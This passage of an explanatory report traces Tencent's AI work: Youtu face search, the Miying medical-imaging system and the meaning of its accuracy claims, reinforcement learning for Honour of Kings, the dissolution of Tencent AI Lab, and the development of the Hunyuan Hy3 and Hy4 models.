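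It doesn't show whether the answers were right, either. Wang's slides do include success rates for a Youtu system that searches a library of a million faces. The right person came first more than 95% of the time with identity photos and selfies, and more than 85% of the time with images from ordinary surveillance. These are Tencent's own figures, and Wang added that the results depended on the quality of the photo library.

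### Miying and the trouble with 90% accuracy

Tencent launched Miying, its first medical AI product, in August 2017. It examines medical images to help doctors decide who may have a disease. *Building chain of medical AI innovations, Tencent establishes national new-generation medical imaging* (2018), a news item from the editors of the medical AI journal JMAI, describes it as a joint project led by Tencent's Internet Plus unit, with technology from Tencent AI Lab, Youtu Lab and other teams. Miying began with early oesophageal cancer, and within about half a year Tencent had extended it to lung nodules, diabetic eye disease, and stomach and breast cancer.

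In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Tencent to build a national AI platform for medical imaging. During the annual session of China's legislature the following March, Ma suggested promoting AI-assisted diagnosis first in regions with poor medical services.

In its results for 2017, Tencent wrote that it was deploying Miying in close to 100 hospitals, with "accuracy rates of over 90%" for diagnosing oesophageal cancer. JMAI's editors put the number at more than 100 by spring 2018. They are not a neutral source, because their publisher had just agreed to produce medical AI journals with Tencent. Their article also had no outside peer review.

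The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Tencent didn't define it. It could be the share of all images that Miying judged correctly, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags), or its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). Even a system that scores 90% on all three can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people tested have the disease.

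Suppose that a city screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have the cancer, with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. (These numbers are hypothetical and don't describe Miying's performance.)

| | Have cancer | Don't have cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Test gives the all-clear | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The test is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 people, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 45 of the 1,040 alarms, about one in 23, are real. A program that labeled everyone healthy would be 99.5% accurate but would miss every case.

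Most of the alarms are false because healthy people vastly outnumber the sick. In a specialist clinic where half the patients had the cancer, the same test would raise 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones among 10,000 people, so a doctor could take an alarm much more seriously. In the screening example, raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 100.

Miying's value depended a great deal on where hospitals used it. In December 2017 Tencent's charitable foundation helped to organise a screening programme for early oesophageal cancer in the city of Jieyang. Such programmes tend to produce many false alarms. A test can still be worthwhile if it is cheap and doctors can check the alarms safely, but the regions that Ma wanted to help first had the fewest specialists to check them. He suggested that doctors there consult experts elsewhere by video. Tencent's results did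 not give the sensitivity, the specificity or the expected number of cases, which a health official would need to judge whether the plan would work.

### Learning to play Honour of Kings

The laboratory documented its work on the mobile game Honour of Kings much more fully. It is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, in which two teams of five fight across a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and the first team to destroy the other's base wins.

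In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) started with the one-against-one mode, where both sides play the same hero. People mostly use this mode for practice, so there were few good human games to imitate, and the program learned by playing against versions of itself. Every 133 milliseconds it chose an action, its direction and its target. It earned points for protecting its towers and collecting gold, and lost points for dying, so it got feedback long before a match ended. The researchers also blocked moves that couldn't work, such as walking into an obstacle. In a test with one hero, this cut the training time from 80 hours to 65 but made the program no stronger.

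Thousands of processors ran the game at once, and some of the matches came from versions of the program that were out of date by the time the training software used them. Old data can upset proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training method the researchers started from. For each move, PPO computes a ratio, *r*, of how likely the new version is to choose the move to how likely the old version was. It multiplies *r* by the move's advantage, *A*, which is positive if the move turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. When a bad move has a very large *r*, the product is a huge negative number, and a single example can throw the training off course. Ye and colleagues therefore set a floor for bad moves:

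$$\max\big(\min(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A),\ cA\big)$$

Ordinary PPO's clip function holds *r* between 0.8 and 1.2 here, because ε was set to 0.2. The new part is the floor, *cA*, with *c* set to 3. If *r* is 50 and *A* is −1, ordinary PPO gives −50, and the floor raises this to −3.

Training one hero took 48 graphics processors and 18,000 ordinary processor cores, which generated the equivalent of about 500 years of human play each day. One hero beat the game's built-in opponent every time after about six hours of training and reached professional level after about 70 hours. The laboratory then invited five professionals to play best-of-five matches with heroes they specialised in. The program won all five matches and lost only one game. At a public event in Shanghai in August 2019, which offered a $600 smartphone to anyone who beat the program, it won 2,096 of 2,100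 games.

### From one hero to forty

The full game is harder to learn, partly because its heroes play differently and can combine in many ways. OpenAI's program for the similar game Dota 2 handled 17 heroes, which allow about 4.9 million line-ups of two teams, while 40 heroes allow about 214 billion. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers from Tencent AI Lab and the company's TiMi game studio found that a program trained on random line-ups from the start learned far too slowly.

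They started with fixed match-ups, which were easier to learn. They divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, split each group into two evenly matched teams, and trained a separate "teacher" network on each match-up. Next they trained one larger network to copy the four teachers' choices and their estimates of who was ahead, a process called distillation. They then trained this network on random line-ups. The three stages took 336 hours on 320 graphics processors and 35,000 processor cores. A network that skipped the first two stages was still well short of the target after 480 hours.

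A separate program chose heroes before a match. It used Monte Carlo tree search, as Fine Art had for Go, to look ahead through possible picks, and a second network estimated each line-up's chance of winning.

Between February and April 2020, the system won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. Tencent then put it into the public version of the game for the first five days of May, where only top-ranked players could challenge it. It won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. By comparison, OpenAI had tested its program in 7,257 public matches. Few laboratories could have arranged a test this large, which illustrates the advantage Ma claimed for a company with many application scenarios.

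The results leave little doubt that the system was stronger than its human opponents under the test conditions, which favoured it somewhat. Honour of Kings had 101 heroes by October 2020, but human opponents had to choose from the 40 that the system had been trained on. The system also received exact data from the game's software, while people had to read the screen. Its reaction time of 193 milliseconds and its rate of about 80 actions a minute were plausible for a human, and top players acted at almost the same rate. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) treats the larger choice of heroes as a substantial advance on OpenAI's program, but notes that Honour of Kings is a simpler game than Dota 2, with a smaller map and fewer skills for each hero.

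By then the research had reached the games business, as Tencent had promised in Chengdu. Designers had needed months of human matches on test servers to learn whether a change to a hero was fair, so the researchers built them a tool that used self-playing programs instead. Ordinary players got much weaker versions of the system as opponents, because most people would not enjoy losing 98% of their matches. The researchers also made a simple program to take over when someone dropped out of a casual match. Professionals learned from the full-strength version, which rarely used the standard human opening. One coach called its way of sharing resources "a bit weird but effective", and said copying parts of its style had brought slightly more gold and experience at some stages of a match.

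## From Tencent AI Lab to the Hunyuan models

Tencent AI Lab also worked outside games. It built tFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and tried AI in drug development and agriculture, according to The Heart of Machines' *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements* (2026). ("Mixed elements" is a machine translation of "Hunyuan".) More than a hundred Tencent products, including WeChat, QQ and QQ Music, used the lab's technology.

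Zhang Zhengyou ran the laboratory until June 2024, when Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president, replaced him. Zhang Zhengyou remained in charge of Robotics X. Yu Dong, whom Tencent put in charge of the Seattle site in 2017, resigned at the end of 2025. By then, both scientists hired to lead the laboratory in its early days had left.

### One outlet for three teams

In 2021 Tencent made its cloud business the only outlet for the AI services of Youtu Lab, Tencent AI Lab and WeChat AI. 王 and colleagues connect the decision with industry-wide problems, including the high upfront cost of AI projects and the difficulty of reusing one customer's solution for another. Wu Yunsheng, the head of Youtu, said the same year that AI specialists who don't know an industry build things that never quite fit its needs.

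The decision covered only sales, and the teams stayed separate. This worked while each team made separate programs for separate jobs, but it was much less suited to the next kind of AI.

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on an enormous amount of it. This gives it general abilities that developers can adapt to tasks such as translation, programming and search. Because the first stage of training takes so many chips and so much data, a company usually gets more from one strong model shared across its products than from many weak ones trained by small teams.

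Yao Shunyu (not Yao Xing, who started the laboratory) now leads Hunyuan. He explained the change in a conversation published as Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). He said that a method like AlphaGo's worked only for board games and a translation model could only translate, while the new training methods are a "universal hammer". Even a model meant only for programming needs to be good at conversation, search and reasoning. Fine Art and the Honour of Kings program were both of the older, single-purpose kind.

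### The first Hunyuan models

The name Hunyuan is older than Tencent's chatbot project. TechNode's *Tencent assembles team to develop ChatGPT rival* (2023), which relies on a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, mentions that Tencent had already used a Hunyuan model to place and target advertisements. So the first versions date from February 2023 at the latest, and Tencent used them for advertising, which Ma had identified in 2017 as a use for machine learning.

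The new project was called HunyuanAide, and Zhang Zhengyou led it while he was still head of Tencent AI Lab. The cloud, games and WeChat units contributed executives. TMTPost's *Tencent Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Project Led by Chief Scientist* listed at least seven team leaders and seven sponsors. The arrangement was a way to get the business groups to work together without merging their teams, but having so many people in charge may have made quick decisions difficult.

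The laboratory's clearest contribution to the project is Zhang Zhengyou's role. The project's plan also relied on "stable reinforcement learning algorithms", and the laboratory had years of experience with reinforcement learning in games. Its researchers plausibly worked on this part, but the early reports name the executives and not the people who built the model.

Tencent unveiled Hunyuan on 7 September 2023 at its Global Digital Ecosystem Summit in Shenzhen. It invited companies in China to test the model through Tencent Cloud and to fine-tune it, or train it a little further, for their own purposes. Yicai's *China’s Tencent Unveils Its First General Large Language AI Model Hunyuan* reports that the model had more than 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It had been trained on more than two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

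Reuters (2023) reported Tencent's claim that Hunyuan was already the foundation of more than 50 of its products and services. Yicai wrote only that 50 products were "connected" to it, a weaker claim, since a product can use a model for one small feature. Still, Tencent had followed the order of its 2017 roadmap, putting the model into its own products before selling it to others. This was easier this time because one model could serve all 50 products.

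### From the light bulb to the leaking ship

Ma was in no hurry at first. At the shareholder meeting in May 2023, he said he had originally seen AI as an opportunity that comes once in ten years, but now thought it was one that comes every few hundred years, like electricity. Over such a long period, he said, inventing the light bulb a month earlier made little difference. TMTPost also quotes him as calling many companies "too hasty" and suggesting that they wanted to lift their share prices.

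He said the important thing was to build a solid base of algorithms, computing power, data and, above all, application scenarios. His 2017 list was nearly the same, but it had talent instead of algorithms. Leaving out talent looks unfortunate in hindsight, because by 2026 he was telling staff how much Tencent had changed to attract it.

The light bulb comparison is right for a one-month delay but less helpful for a delay of a year or two, during which competitors can improve a product and get people used to it.

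In January 2024 Ma told staff that Tencent could "finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies" in AI, according to Reuters' *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI*. He said Tencent was not the leader but was "not too behind". He wanted to use Hunyuan to make existing businesses more efficient instead of rushing out AI products. He did not expect a massive application built around AI in the next one or two years.

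That forecast was wrong. In the week of 8 to 14 December 2025, just inside his two years, 155 million people used Doubao, the AI assistant from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* (2026) quotes this figure from the research firm QuestMobile. DeepSeek, made by the Chinese AI company of the same name, had 81.56 million weekly users, and Tencent's own assistant, Yuanbao, had 20.84 million.

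Ma's tone changed as these products grew. TMTPost describes him as cautious in 2024 but calling for "integration" and "investment" in 2025. At the staff meeting on 26 January 2026, he admitted that Tencent had been slow and that its AI infrastructure, the machines and software for training and running models, was a weak spot. He said AI was the only Tencent business line that currently deserved heavy spending.

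Ma still preferred patience, though. Wu (2026), in *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻*, quotes him saying that companies have different genes and that Tencent's style is to advance steadily. At the same time, the company was preparing to give away a billion yuan in cash to Yuanbao users over the Spring Festival. Ma hoped to repeat the success of 2015, when WeChat handed out 500 million yuan during the New Year television gala and made its payment service popular.

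At the shareholder meeting of 13 May 2026, someone asked Ma whether Tencent lagged in AI. He said that a year earlier Tencent believed it had got on board, "but later found out that the ship was leaking". Now, he said, it was standing on the ship but couldn't yet sit down. His confidence in January 2024 had therefore been at least partly misplaced, and by his account Tencent noticed the problem only after May 2025.

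The repairs were expensive. Tencent reported an operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, or 84.4 billion without its new AI products, according to Zhang Yushuo in *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. Those products therefore cost about 8.8 billion yuan more than they earned that quarter. Tencent could afford the loss, but it could not have hidden it in a research budget, as it perhaps could have hidden the cost of a laboratory of 70 scientists.

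### How Tencent closed the laboratory

Tencent reorganised its AI research in December 2025. It created new departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing, which took over people and machines that had been scattered across the business groups. It also appointed Yao Shunyu, then 27 and formerly a researcher at OpenAI, as chief AI scientist. He reports to Martin Lau, Tencent's president, and leads work on the Hunyuan language model and AI infrastructure.

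Yao Shunyu is known for ReAct, a way of making a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. He recalled connecting a model to Wikipedia in July 2022 and watching it answer a question from a page over several steps. Programs that work this way are now called agents, and Tencent designed its new models mainly for use in them.

On Friday 20 March 2026, Tencent told staff that it was dissolving the laboratory. Caixin reported that Tencent kept only the centre for collaboration with universities. Some staff moved to Yao Shunyu's Hunyuan team. The head of the multimodal department, which works on images, video and sound, was to report to Lu Shan, still president of the Technology and Engineering Group. Jiang Jie lost the laboratory but kept his other duties. The Heart of Machines does not report how many people moved.

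Language and multimodal research thus still had separate heads. Four months later, on 24 July, Tencent merged Hunyuan's language and multimodal departments into one foundation model department under Yao Shunyu. Yicai's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026) links the staff changes that followed to slow progress. Hunyuan had released no new multimodal model since November 2025, and its latest video model couldn't generate video and matching sound in the same step, as models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Kling AI could.

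### Hy3 and Hy4

In March 2026 Tencent planned to launch the next Hunyuan model in April and was developing an agent for WeChat, according to Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026). A preview of the model, now called Hy3, appeared that month to a lukewarm reception, and the finished version followed on 6 July. Kim (2026) reports in *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개…코딩·에이전트 성능 강화* that Tencent kept the model's structure and improved the model with better data and much more reinforcement learning.

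Hy3 has 295 billion parameters but uses only about 21 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that its network contains 192 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects eight of them for each token. The model therefore needs less computation than its full size suggests, although the computers running it still have to hold all the parameters in memory. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan Hy3, integrates model across multiple products* (2026) lists Yuanbao, ima, Marvis and the agents WorkBuddy (for office work) and CodeBuddy (for programming) among the products that use it. Outside developers paid one yuan per million tokens of input and four per million of output.

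Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 on 28 August with 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. It can take in more than a million tokens at once, about four times as many as Hy3. Tencent (2026) launched the full model on 4 November, and it was the first in the series that could also interpret images. Wu (2026) reported in *腾讯混元Hy4发布，胜负手押在办公协同* that Tencent's game developers helped to train it for their own work, such as programming the rules of a game.

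On 20 November Tencent published Hy4's weights, the model's trained parameters. Developers can download them and run the model on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Because Tencent can't take back a downloaded model, this comes closer than the cloud services did to the house of their own that Ma promised partners in 2017. But few small companies have the hardware to run a model this large.

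### Continuation or restart

One can read Hunyuan as "AI in All" with better technology. Tencent still expects its products to give it an advantage, and Ma still describes them that way. On the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Pony Ma on AI investments*, he said the core businesses provided cash for AI and "use cases for future AI deployments", another term for application scenarios.

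Yao Shunyu explained more precisely what the products contribute. Questions in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, tend to be long, exact and self-contained, while people using Yuanbao type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. These conversations reveal faults that benchmarks miss, which was one of his main reasons for releasing a preview of Hy3 first. The conversations also help with post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. The chat and search skills the model gained from Yuanbao then carried over to ima and WorkBuddy.

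In 2017, by contrast, what Tencent learned from its app store about people's taste in apps did not improve face filters in QQ. If Yao Shunyu is right about how skills transfer, having many different products is more useful to Tencent now than it was then.

He also showed that he meant it by sending his strongest post-training engineers to improve Yuanbao before his team's own pre-training (the first, most expensive stage) was ready. He wanted to keep Yuanbao's users because he would need them for later models. Many of his colleagues didn't understand the decision, and he had to work hard to persuade them.

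The advantage has limits. Yao Shunyu called pre-training "relatively product-agnostic", and Lau had told analysts in May 2023 that Tencent was collecting training data from across the entire internet, so the enormous collection of WeChat conversations that impressed observers in 2017 was not what got Hunyuan started. Yao Shunyu was also speaking on stage at a Tencent event, answering questions from a Tencent executive, Dowson Tong. Even there, he ranked the company's products second among his reasons for joining, after its culture.

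The other reading is that Tencent started again. Yao Shunyu said his team "completely rebuilt the infrastructure" for pre-training and reinforcement learning and made massive changes to the data and the tests. Ma described the work similarly in May. When Tong asked what had changed in Hy3, Yao Shunyu named infrastructure, data and good judgement, and called the algorithms relatively simple. He mentioned nothing inherited from Tencent AI Lab. Staff who moved from the laboratory on 20 March had at most about six weeks before the preview came out, so they can't have shaped it much unless they had helped earlier. They may have contributed more to the finished Hy3 and to Hy4.

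"Restart" is the better description of the technology, but the sharpest technical break came within Hunyuan's own history, because Yao Shunyu's team replaced the system behind the earlier Hunyuan models rather than one left over from 2017. Tencent has kept its business plan of building AI for products with many users, learning from those users and selling the result through its cloud. It no longer assumes that several separate teams, each with its own research, are a good way to do this.

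### Has Tencent fallen behind?

At the end of 2025, Doubao had more than seven times as many weekly users as Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao. TMTPost argued that this lead would be hard to reverse. Tencent had often let others go first in games and social media and then overtaken them, but in AI, it argued, a lead grows because more users bring more data, which improves the model and attracts more money and talent.

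TMTPost's own examples weaken the argument. Alibaba's newly launched Qianwen was quickly catching up with Tencent's Yuanbao, which had been out for more than a year. If a newcomer can do that, an early lead is not decisive, although in this case the shrinking lead was Tencent's.

Yao Shunyu responded to the criticism on 5 June 2026, saying that AI was "a long-term game" whose second half had only just begun (quoted in Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). By the "second half" he means a period in which good methods are widely known and the hard part is finding the right problems for them. He compared the moment to the 1970s, when personal computers were new, and said that a future with ChatGPT and Claude Code as the only super apps would be "a very bleak world". He added that detours were normal for anyone doing something for the first time.

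This argument is about whether Tencent can still win, and making it means conceding most of the complaint about the past. It also resembles Ma's light bulb analogy from 2023. Waiting did not help Tencent then, so the argument needs some evidence that the company is now moving faster. One sign is that Tencent released two generations of models within about seven months, from the Hy3 preview to the finished Hy4.

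According to Yicai, Tong wrote in Tencent's internal magazine in August that it would be impossible to feel no anxiety, and that a severe shortage of computing power had slowed both training and products. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, had said in May that Tencent Cloud had long lacked enough graphics processors to meet demand. He also said that processors used for advertising quickly raise revenue, while those used for Hunyuan are a longer-term bet. Some of the shortage may reflect how Tencent chose to use its chips, not just how many it could buy.

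The quality of the models is harder to judge. Hy3 scored 78.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, which was high for an open model but below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web, it scored highest of the models compared. For Hy4, the team stopped publishing results on some common benchmarks, including SWE-Bench, which Yao Shunyu had helped to create. The team said that top models' scores had bunched near the maximum and that it preferred newer, harder tests. This is reasonable for developers, but it makes Hy4 harder to compare with Hy3 or older rivals.

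In a public question session on 21 November, the team admitted that Hy4 often reasons for too long before it answers and that its creative writing needs work. Yicai's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) also reports that models from Hunyuan's Chinese rivals ByteDance and Kimi are approaching a trillion parameters. Tencent plans to make the next Hunyuan model much larger, though size alone doesn't make a model better. Asked whether it could reach the frontier while restrictions limit its supply of advanced chips, the team said it was getting as much as possible out of the ones it had.
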